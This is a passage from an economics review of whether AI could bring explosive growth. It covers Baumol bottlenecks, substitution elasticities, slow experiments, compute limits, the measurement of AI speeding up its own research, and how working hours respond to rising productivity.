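Growth starts at Davidson's threshold and falls towards 10%, the rate of the slower product, even though neither industry has slowed down. Faster progress in A would make its share of spending fall sooner. Vollrath stressed that this decline in growth does not depend on whether ideas are getting harder to find.

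Growth slows in this example but remains fast. If workers and machines can move freely between the two industries, total output after ten years is about seven times what it was at the start. The economy ends up growing by 10% a year, several times the present rate, because product B improves by that much. Growth would fade to nothing only if B did not improve. Vollrath accepted that if AI could raise productivity by at least 20% a year in every product, the economy would tend towards 20% growth. He doubted that it could do this for a massage, a restaurant meal or an exercise class.

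### How large the ceiling is

The same reasoning sets a limit on how much AI can add to output when it becomes superb at some tasks and does nothing for the rest. Economists often describe an economy of this kind with the equation

output = [s × a^ρ + (1 − s) × b^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here s is the share of tasks that AI takes over, counting every task as equally important. The amount done of each of those tasks is a, and the amount done of each remaining task is b. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily tasks replace one another, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). A negative ρ gives an elasticity below 1, which makes the tasks complements.

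If a and b both start at 1, output is also 1. Now let AI raise a without limit while b stays the same. Because ρ is negative, a^ρ shrinks towards zero. For example, when ρ is −1, a^ρ is simply 1 ÷ a, and a thousandfold improvement reduces it to 0.001. The first term disappears, and output rises only to

(1 − s)^(1/ρ).

With half the tasks automated and ρ at −1, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.5, or twice the original output. A tenfold improvement in the automated tasks already raises output by 82%, so any further improvement in them, however large, can add only another 18% of the original output.

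Jones and Davidson disagreed about this calculation. Jones wrote that with "the usual bottleneck parameter", if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson thought the standard value of ρ was −½, an elasticity of two thirds, and found that output would quadruple in the same scenario. The formula gives a doubling if ρ is −1, and a gain of only 50% if ρ is about −1.7, an elasticity of about 0.37.

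Jones may have assumed something else. He said the figure came from a calculation for another paper, but didn't name the paper or give the value of his parameter. In the model Jones and Liu presented a year later, the gain from perfecting machines depends on the share of income that already goes to machines, not on the number of tasks they perform. If machines did half the tasks but received a third of income, the formula would use one third in place of s. With ρ at −1, the gain would then be exactly 50%, matching his figure. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, Jones was calculating something different.

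The next table gives the ceiling for three values of ρ and how many years of 30% growth it would take to reach each one.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.5 (elasticity 0.67) | ρ = −1 (elasticity 0.5) | ρ = −1.7 (elasticity 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times; 5 years | 2 times; 3 years | 1.5 times; 1.5 years |
| 90% | 100 times; 18 years | 10 times; 9 years | 3.9 times; 5 years |
| 99% | 10,000 times; 35 years | 100 times; 18 years | 15 times; 10 years |

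The last few tasks matter a great deal. With ρ at −1, automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by ten, and automating another 9% multiplies it by ten again. Every ceiling in the table also allows at least a year of 30% growth, which is all Davidson's definition requires. But the ceiling doesn't determine how fast the economy approaches it. If AI took thirty years to spread through half the economy's tasks, even Davidson's fourfold gain would add less than 5% a year.

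The table holds b fixed, which assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, b would rise to 1 ÷ (1 − s), and every ceiling would rise by the same factor. With half the tasks automated, Davidson's ceiling would be eight times and the ceiling for ρ = −1 would be four times. Output would double even if no task could replace any other, because twice as many people would be doing the remaining work. A 50% gain from automating half of all tasks is therefore possible only if the displaced workers cannot move so easily, or if machines were already doing those tasks.

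Ben Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies this reasoning to research, where the gain from AI again depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### What the elasticity is likely to be

The ceiling for 99% automation ranges from 15 times to 10,000 times, depending on a number that economists cannot observe directly. The nearest evidence is on how easily firms replace workers with machines in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of many studies, in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average elasticity of 0.3. Of the more recent papers they cite, Oberfield and Raval's gives 0.5 to 0.7 and Young's gives around 0.4 to 0.5.

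These estimates probably overstate how easily one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms can respond by giving a person's job to a machine, which raises the elasticity between machines and workers without making the tasks more interchangeable. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits and use 0.3 in their own model. At 0.3, automating half of all tasks raises output by about 35%, automating 90% multiplies it by 2.7, and automating 99% multiplies it by about 7. On this evidence, the elasticity behind the 50% figure in Ben Jones's review is easier to defend than Davidson's two thirds, which is near the top of the range.

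But all the estimates describe past machinery, and the elasticity may change as AI spreads. Epoch AI's *GATE* model also uses a single constant ρ. Epoch called this quite simplified and wrote that the real pattern is likely to be much richer and to change over time.

Jones and Tonetti also calculated ceilings from shares of GDP, which, unlike shares of tasks, statisticians measure. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. They then considered all the work that can be done remotely on a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assumed that half of this pays for such work. Automating that third of the economy perfectly would raise GDP by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (their draft has 18%), by 50% at 0.5, and to 3.4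 times its present level at 0.75.

An increase of 19% is very small for unlimited free office work, partly because the calculation again assumes that the office workers do nothing afterwards. If they moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the same equation would give a gain of about 48%. That is still less than two years of growth at 30%, so the remaining jobs would still hold back growth. This result assumes that AI can do only office work, whereas Davidson's argument concerned AI that could also do manual work, through robots.

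### More machines for the same journey

In Davidson's models, automating every task would remove the bottleneck, because an economy could then build as many machines as it needed. Jones doubted that full automation would be enough. If AI made every car drive itself, driving would no longer take labour, but a second car would not get a passenger to work any sooner, because the trip is limited by the speed of travel and the traffic. A million more cars would slow everyone down. Jones thought the same was true of mending a broken bone or eating a nice meal, and pointed out that transport, health care and restaurants are large industries.

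Getting around this kind of limit takes an invention, such as a much faster vehicle, rather than more of an existing machine. If the objection is right, explosive growth therefore depends more heavily on AI's ability to speed up research, which may have bottlenecks of its own. The objection applies less to mines, factories and power stations, because their output can rise a long way with more machines to run them, and many people still lack goods that such machines could make.

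Davidson replied to Jones that AI could do a great deal without any new infrastructure. If an AI system could learn as well as the best people, it could become a world-class doctor, lawyer, teacher, therapist or programmer by studying material already online. Since firms can copy software, everyone could have as much expert help as they wanted, and it would be better than what most people get now. Excellent thinking is in short supply, so Davidson expected large gains before the Baumol effect made such thinking less important.

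Jones saw no reason for such a delay, because the price of a service falls as soon as more of it is available. He is right that the share of spending starts to fall immediately, as it does in the two-product example. But total output in that example still rises sevenfold in ten years, so growth can be very fast for a while even as the share falls. How long growth can stay that fast depends on the ceiling.

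Davidson's other suggestions would raise the ceiling by letting AI contribute to more tasks. An AI system could guide a plumber or factory worker through a job in real time, and the large pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers suggests that good guidance is valuable. If versatile robots existed, AI could direct them to do manufacturing and construction work without a human worker. Guidance would raise b by improving the tasks people still do, while robots would raise s. Robots matter more in the long run, because without them the remaining work would still depend on how fast people can do it.

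Vollrath accepted that if AI invented an entirely new type of good, people would move some of their spending to it and growth could stay high for a time. Davidson gave the example of treatments that let people live for more than a thousand years, for which they might pay a great deal. The effect on growth depends partly on how much people would want such goods, but economic models also differ in how they represent new products. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, so a tractor counts as a new way of tilling soil, not a new task. In their model, adding an essential task could even reduce output, because that task could also hold up production. They tried a version in which people invent new varieties of goods and reported that many of its predictions were the same, but they left a full treatment to later work.

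### How fast the weak links disappear

Ben Jones, Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones put these ideas into a model of growth under AI in a 2017 paper. In the model, machines take over a rising share of tasks at a pace the economists took as given, while people and machines stay equally productive at any particular task. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as stressing that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation, but also finding that growth can be explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In his review, Ben Jones therefore mainly doubts whether automation could ever be that complete.

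Jones and Liu extended the model by allowing machines to improve at the tasks they already do. Automation raises machines' share of income because they do more of the work, but better machines lower that share because their products become cheap. When these two effects balance, the share stays constant and the economy can grow steadily forever, even though machines never take over every task. People concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks and do more of each. But the effects may not balance. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models machines that improve as they gather data, finds that the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect when tasks are complements or weak substitutes, so the machines' share rises.

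Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit the whole "weak links", after the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. To see how this had worked out in practice, they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate what share of each task machines had taken over by a given year. For American private business as a whole, the estimate rose from about a third of tasks in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

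They combined these figures with official statistics and estimated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had improved at theirs. They also estimated that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks that year, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. This supports the idea that growth comes from extending automation to more tasks rather than perfecting it in a few.

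The measurements are uncertain. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is twice the true figure, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The March 2026 draft also warns that its numbers may change. It puts the gap at 3 points or more across the industries studied, down from 5 or more in the February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026).

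Jones and Tonetti then used their model to project future growth. If machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. Whether people keep doing a few tasks forever makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, because the economy is still far from automating the others.

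The faster scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, well above the actual rate, then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Growth passes 30% before then, though the infinite income itself is not a forecast. Under these assumptions, even a model built to show how weak links slow growth produces explosive growth well before 2100.

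As in Korinek's test, the long-run result depends on whether returns are increasing. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a single number, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. The number is 0.95 in the slower scenario and 2.06 in the faster one. Their approximate formula gives about 1 for the slower scenario at their elasticity of 0.3. Raising the elasticity to 0.5, which is within the range of published estimates, and leaving everything else unchanged gives about 1.3. Growth would then eventually explode in the slower scenario too, although the early acceleration could still be slow.

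If people must always do 5% of tasks, perfect automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they keep, which is 0.5% a year in the model. Jones and Tonetti suggest that looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class could remain human work for at least several decades. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Chad Jones makes the same point about research. Computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and faster growth requires automating the vast majority of such weak links.

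Critics of this work mostly dispute how long that will take. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously they take weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner than Chad Jones assumes and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor doesn't offer a rival model, but *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a formal version of the argument, a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues. In that model, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads fast enough.

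In Jones and Liu's model, if the machines' share of income is constant and the elasticity is 0.5, income per person grows by about 2% a year when machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. For growth of 30%, machines would have to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, which would halve the number left to people in little more than five years. The required rate is about 8% at Davidson's elasticity of two thirds and about 17% at an elasticity of 0.3. The fastest industry that Jones and Tonetti measured was computers and electronics, where machines took over 4.2% of the remaining tasks a year between 1987 and 2017.

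## Whether harder-to-find ideas and slow experiments limit AI research

Jones's travel example suggests that explosive growth depends on how much AI can speed up research. Research has become harder over the decades, and much of it relies on experiments that take a long time no matter how quickly researchers think. The reviewers disagreed about whether these obstacles would stop AI from accelerating growth.

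### Falling research productivity

Economists measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of technology by the research effort behind it. If twice as many researchers produce the same 2% growth, research productivity has halved. Something like this has happened in rich countries, where, as Davidson noted, the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while income per person has grown at a constant rate.

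Bloom, Chad Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found the same pattern in individual industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a steady pace, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping growth constant from 2021 to 2100 would take nearly 70 times as much research effort.

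Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 0.32 for λ ÷ (1 − φ) in the United States supports the same conclusion. At that value, doubling the level of technology takes almost nine times the research effort.

Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because researchers have more to learn. Ben Jones argued in 2009 that as knowledge grows, each person can master a smaller share of it, so new researchers take longer to catch up and then work in narrower fields. Vollrath recommended this work to Davidson. In his 2025 paper, Jones suggested that AI might avoid this problem because it can combine knowledge from many fields. If so, research would get harder more slowly for AI systems than the historical record suggests. It would still get harder, because earlier researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

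### A research force that grows faster

Vollrath accepted that ideas were getting harder to find but called the use of AI in research "the single best argument" for explosive growth. The number of human researchers cannot outgrow the population for long, whereas firms can keep building AI systems. He compared a research workforce that grows by 2% a year with a stock of AI that grows by 20%, and concluded that productivity should grow about ten times as fast in the second case.

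His result follows from the research equation, in which the growth rate of technology, g, depends in the long run on n, the growth rate of research input:

g = λ × n ÷ (1 − φ).

Raising n from 2% to 20% multiplies g by ten for any λ and any φ below 1. Harder-to-find ideas lower g by the same proportion before and after the rise in n, so the increase is still tenfold, but they can keep growth from reaching 30%.

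| λ ÷ (1 − φ) | Growth of technology if n is 2% | Growth of technology if n is 20% | n needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.6% | 6.4% | 94% |
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% | 15% |

With the estimate of 0.32, technology grows by only 6.4% a year when the stock of AI grows by 20% a year. Research input would have to roughly double every year to raise technology growth to 30%. Output could grow faster than technology, because AI systems would also add to the workforce in factories and offices.

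Technology growth would take time to reach the higher rate. If λ is 1 and all research input starts growing by 20% a year, technology growth would take a little over a decade to reach half its new rate and more than twenty years to reach nine tenths of it. AI might also start as a small part of the research force. If AI systems at first did one hundredth as much research as people, they would take more than 25 years to catch up at Vollrath's growth rates.

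These delays would be much shorter if the stock of AI grew faster than Vollrath supposed, as it does now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year. That pace is unlikely to last until 2100, but a few years of it would increase the stock as much as decades of growth at 20% a year.

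Gaggl compared research to fishing in a pond that contains a large but finite number of ideas. The remaining ideas become harder to find as the stock falls, which would explain why a growing number of researchers has produced only steady growth. He thought AI might become intelligent enough to keep finding ideas at a high and constant rate, even while people still had to make the physical products. Growth would then rise above 2%. He didn't know whether it would pass 30%, but asked why it should not.

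A finite stock of ideas limits how long growth can last more than how fast it can be. If the remaining ideas were enough to multiply output a thousandfold, an economy growing by 2% a year would use them up in about 350 years, and one growing by 30% would do so in about 26. That is still long enough to meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

### Experiments that take time

Vollrath and Gaggl treated research mainly as the discovery of ideas. Jones agreed that AI could in theory change the path of growth by doing the work of human researchers, but he pointed out that researchers also have to test their ideas in the real world.

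He compared a theory to a mathematical curve drawn through a set of points, each a known fact. Infinitely many curves pass through the same points. A scientist can pick the simplest, but nature may be more complicated, and surprising facts have often overturned neat theories. Choosing between the curves requires new points, which come from experiments. If an AI system needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator near Geneva) to test its theories, people would wait a long time for the result.

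Slow experiments can greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. A ten-year project might need four years of thinking and six years of building equipment and running experiments. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project to six years, making research about 1.7 times as fast. A more intelligent AI would save no more time unless it found a way to shorten the experiments.

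AI might well reduce the need for slow experiments. Better analysis could show that half the planned experiments were unnecessary, or that a laboratory could run several at once rather than waiting for each result. Accurate simulations could replace others. The strength of Jones's objection therefore depends on how much experimental work careful thought can save. This probably varies a great deal between fields, because some experiments, such as medical trials that have to follow patients for five years, can't be shortened.

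Jones also cited two limits from his 2017 paper with Aghion and Chad Jones. A search may run out of useful ideas, as in Gaggl's pond, and the laws of physics may prevent some processes from improving much further. Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI. If code already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, researchers can at most double it.

Research slows as ideas get harder to find, but a research workforce that grows fast enough can compensate. Slow experiments are harder to overcome, because adding researchers does not make a trial finish sooner or an accelerator easier to build. Running out of ideas to find or reaching a physical limit would cap how advanced technology can become, but has little bearing on how fast it gets there. If the cap is high, explosive growth could continue for decades before reaching it, whereas slow experiments could prevent that growth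 from starting.

### How far AI could speed up a laboratory

Jones quantified the problem in 2025 by modelling a laboratory with a fixed budget. Its research consists of many tasks. People do some of them and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers, do the rest. The parameter θ (theta), which Jones mostly set to −1, determines how strongly slow tasks hold up the others, much as ρ does in the ceiling formula for the whole economy.

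Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, close to the non-labour share of research spending in official US figures. If AI makes the machines' tasks free and instantaneous, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks and do 50% more of each. The machines' tasks also no longer hold up the others, which makes research another 50% faster. Progress becomes 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast.

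More generally, if a share r of the original budget went to tasks that AI cannot do, perfect AI multiplies the rate of progress by 1 ÷ r². The table shows this multiplier for a laboratory that originally spends a third of its budget on machines.

| Tasks that AI does perfectly | r | Rate of progress multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
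| That, and 25% of what people do now | 1/2 | 4 |
| That, and 50% of what people do now | 1/3 | 9 |
| That, and 90% of what people do now | 1/15 | 225 |

Jones counts AI as "transformative" if it produces a tenfold acceleration, which matches the step from 3% to 30% growth. Whether AI meets this test depends more on the range of tasks it can do than on how well it does them. With θ at −1, no level of intelligence is enough until AI has taken over about half of researchers' present tasks. If it takes over 80%, machines need to become only about ten times as productive as they are now.

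Jones based his choice of θ partly on a 2019 study that he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was negative in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But they used differences between the people working on a project, not between machines, so the result may not apply to AI. With Davidson's preferred value of −½, the formula becomes 1 ÷ r³, and the acceleration in the last row rises from 225-fold to more than 3,000-fold.

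The multiples also describe only the initial effect. Jones noted that when φ is below 1, a single improvement in AI raises growth more at first than later. Using 0.32 again, with λ at 1, a one-off tenfold acceleration eventually leaves technology about 2.1 times as advanced as it would have been otherwise. Even a 225-fold acceleration leaves it less than six times as advanced, although most of that gain would come in the first five years. The faster growth lasts in Vollrath's calculation because the research force keeps growing, whereas the laboratory in Jones's model has a fixed budget and gets one improvement in its tools.

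Jones expected AI's effect to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, superhuman AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, it might help only modestly. He gave the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It hugely improved one step of drug design, but that alone did little to speed up the rest. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few observations that conflict with existing theory. They treat AI as an aid to human scientists, not a replacement.

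These differences matter because the Baumol effect also applies to the results of research, so slow fields such as medicine would largely determine how fast the economy grows. Jones called this a "double bottleneck" but added that a much smaller acceleration would still be valuable. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year and stayed there, living standards would be about 50 times higher in 150 years.

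### Computing power as the experiment

Jones's objection should be weakest for AI software, since its researchers don't need particle colliders or patients for their experiments. But they do need computing power, because they usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. A shortage of computing power could therefore hold up the research even if AI systems took over the thinking.

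Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research effort can replace computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose sharply over that period relative to the price of computing power. A laboratory that can easily replace staff with computing power should respond by buying much more of it per employee.

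At AI laboratories, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with a rise of about 2.6% in computing power per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. This suggests that plenty of good researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on small models.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, replacing a laboratory's total computing power with the number of experiments it could run at close to full size. They did this because the largest AI models had grown enormously, and a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. By this measure, the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which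 would mean that researchers cannot substitute for large experiments at all.

Whether AI software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips depends largely on which of these estimates is right. If research effort and computing power can easily replace each other, explosive improvement only requires φ + λ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu considered this possible, though the evidence is mixed. If effort and computing power are complements, φ alone must exceed 1, which is hard to believe because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

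The data cannot settle the matter. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for computing power used in research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warned that their result for large experiments could be badly wrong if it had changed.

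Later theory has not removed the uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that must all be done. In the model, better technology lets AI do more research with each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model explicitly leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can show when AI could replace human thinking in research, but not when slow experiments would cancel the benefit.

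A shortage of chips is also easier to relieve than a shortage of particle accelerators. Companies can buy more chips as their revenue rises, and supply has been growing an estimated 3.3-fold a year. A low elasticity would therefore rule out a sudden explosion in software alone, but not a slower acceleration in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips. Electricity, chip factories and money would limit that acceleration.

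### Whether AI already speeds up its own development

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Davidson's reviewer Trammell, asked how close AI development had come to sustaining its own acceleration. By this they meant that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their test multiplies three quantities:

1. The return to research, which is the percentage by which AI algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%. This is λ ÷ (1 − φ) for AI software. They put it at about 1, because both efficiency and research effort had been roughly tripling each year.
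2. The proportional rise in research effort when AI models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests.
3. The effect of more efficient algorithms on that score. On their estimate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep up the pace. The extra 4.5 points of AI capability must therefore double the effective amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each point must increase effective research by at least 15%.

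Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made software engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, because it came from the engineers' own impressions. In a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2–4% a point.

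The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms became three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Changing only that number to ten roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which Anthropic's self-reported gain would pass. If total research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

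Cunningham and colleagues expected the gain per point to keep rising, since better models help with more of the work. But they warned that an acceleration might not last. AI might greatly improve one part of the training process and leave another unchanged, and the unchanged part would soon limit overall progress. Some improvements in algorithms also seem to help mainly in very large models, so without more computing power, further advances would bring smaller and smaller gains.

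### Machine learning since 2021

In his review, Jones wrote that he did not see machine learning coming close to taking over general cognitive functions, which he thought would probably need a different kind of AI. At the time, AI had done little research of its own, but by 2026 machine-learning systems were writing code, running experiments on other models and helping to choose what to try next.

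Much of the evidence for this comes from the laboratories that sell the systems. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions in AI research with those of its models. By its own assessment, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

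The laboratories' published tests show more mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models generally beat people at making a program run better, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at complex debugging. Outside studies are also mixed. In one, experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. Another found weaknesses in how AI systems working on their own chose what to investigate and carried it out.

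Later evidence therefore weighs against Jones's doubt about machine learning, even allowing for some exaggeration by the laboratories. His argument about experiments holds up better. The measurements since 2021 mostly concern AI software, where a computer can often check a result within hours, and they provide little evidence of how much faster a chemist or a doctor could work.

Cunningham and colleagues allowed for this difference by separating the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. They considered it more likely that, in the near term, narrow abilities would accelerate while broad ones did not, with rapid advances in mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry, and slow progress in fields where results are harder to check.

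## Whether people would turn higher productivity into more output

Faster research would raise productivity, but Vollrath thought Davidson's report moved too quickly from there to a rise in output. Output also depends on how many hours people work and how much equipment they use:

output = productivity × inputs.

Output depends on inputs (labour and capital) as well as productivity. People who can make more in an hour may choose to work fewer hours, and people in rich countries work far less than their grandparents did. The difference between productivity and output is easy to ignore at 2% growth, but Vollrath expected it to matter a great deal at 30%.

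### A worker who retires at 35

Vollrath imagined someone who starts work at 21 in an economy where productivity grows by 30% a year. Even if only a third of that growth reaches wages, the worker's pay buys 10% more each year, and nearly four times as much by the age of 35. Vollrath saw no reason why this person could not retire then. Anyone who found early retirement boring could work 15 hours a week, as John Maynard Keynes predicted people would, or work every other year and travel in between.

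A worker whose wants stayed the same, and who kept spending 80% of the starting wage and earned 5% a year on savings, would have about 20 years' worth of starting pay saved by 35. The interest alone would cover the worker's spending in retirement. But colleagues who stayed at work would by then earn almost five times what the retiree spent, and their pay would still be doubling every seven years.

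If everyone behaved like this, Vollrath wrote, output might not rise at all. In his example, productivity rises by 30% and inputs fall by 30%, though a fall of about 23% would be enough to cancel the gain (1.3 × 0.77 ≈ 1). People might manage that for a year, but they would have to repeat it every year to keep output flat. After a decade, about 7% of the original inputs would be left. A 40-hour week would have shrunk to just under three hours, and 93% of the machines and buildings would be gone.

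Buildings last for decades, so capital would probably not fall that fast. If people kept all their capital and cut only their hours, hours would have to fall even faster. Economists often assume that a 1% fall in hours reduces output by about two thirds of 1%. On that assumption, the working week would fall to about 47 minutes after ten years.

A single move to Keynes's 15-hour week would have a much smaller effect. Even if capital fell in the same proportion as hours, the change would offset less than four years of 30% growth, and output would then grow as fast as productivity again. To keep output flat, people would have to keep cutting their hours until they barely worked.

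Vollrath could be right that growth would not meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth, even if inputs fell only slightly each year. If productivity grew by exactly 30% a year, any continuing fall in inputs would keep output growth below the threshold. But an economy growing by 25% a year would still double about every three years, which is much closer to Davidson's forecast than to Vollrath's.

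### How hours respond to income

A higher wage affects working hours in two opposite ways. Time off costs more in lost pay, which encourages people to work longer (the substitution effect), but people are also richer and can afford more time off (the income effect). Hours fall only if the income effect is stronger.

Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor supply in the past, present, and future*, found that the income effect of higher productivity, which leads people to work less, has been slightly stronger over the long run than the substitution effect, which leads them to work more. In 25 countries, yearly hours worked per person fell by about 0.46% a year between 1870 and 1998. Across their data, the usual rate was between 0.3% and 0.5%, slow enough that halving hours would take around 200 years.

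Boppart and Krusell fitted this pattern with a simple rule. If productivity is multiplied by γ (gamma) each year, hours are multiplied by γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν). The parameter ν (nu) measures how much of the gain people take as free time. When ν is 0, hours stay constant, and when it is 1, people take the whole gain as free time and consume no more than before. Vollrath's example of unchanged output requires ν to be 1, which Boppart and Krusell ruled out because consumption has risen with wages.

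If hours fall by 0.4% a year while productivity grows by 2%, ν is about 0.2. The table applies the rule to 30% productivity growth, assuming output and consumption grow at the same rate.

| ν | Yearly change in hours | Growth of output | A 40-hour week after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 30% | 40 hours |
| 0.2 | −5% | 23% | 24 hours |
| 0.5 | −12% | 14% | 11 hours |
| 1 | −23% | none | 3 hours |

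If ν is 0.2, shorter hours would take output growth below Davidson's 30% threshold, but the economy would still become eight times larger in a decade. Productivity growth of 39% would bring output growth back to 30%. The same value of ν suggests that Vollrath's young worker, whose wage grows by 10% a year, would be working about 31 hours a week at age 35.

Even 0.2 may be too high for people in their main working years. In *How Much Does the World Work?*, Gethin and Saez (2026) compiled labour surveys from 160 countries with 97% of the world's population and found that income explains only a small part of the differences in working time. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, worked an average of about 30 hours a week in 1900 and work about the same today, although they are several times richer. Men now work fewer hours, but many more women have paid jobs.

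Boppart and Krusell found that hours per worker had been declining in every developed country they studied. American hours had been stable since the Second World War, but they regarded this as an exception because the rise in women's employment cannot offset shorter hours forever. They predicted a further fall in hours if the share of people in work stopped rising.

Gethin and Saez attribute most of the remaining decline to policy. Teenagers work less in richer countries because they are at school, and older people work less because they have pensions. Once schooling and pension coverage are taken into account, national income no longer predicts how much either group works. For people between those ages, legal limits on working time and the spread of formal employment contracts seem to matter most. If this is right, 30% growth would not shorten the working week until governments or employers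 changed the rules, though higher incomes would make generous pensions easier to afford.

Other economists give income a larger role. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, found that adults work substantially more in poor countries than in rich ones. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, they compared the income effect with the effect of taxes and concluded that income was the main cause of the difference. But their first study also found that within the richest countries, better-paid workers work at least as many hours as others. This makes the early retirement Vollrath describes less likely, although people with high wages may be more ambitious to begin with.

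At 2% growth, wages take about 35 years to double. If they doubled every seven years, people could become rich early enough in life to change their plans, so evidence from slower-growing economies may understate how many would stop working. But rapid wage growth could also delay retirement, because each year of work would pay more than the last.

### When machines do the work

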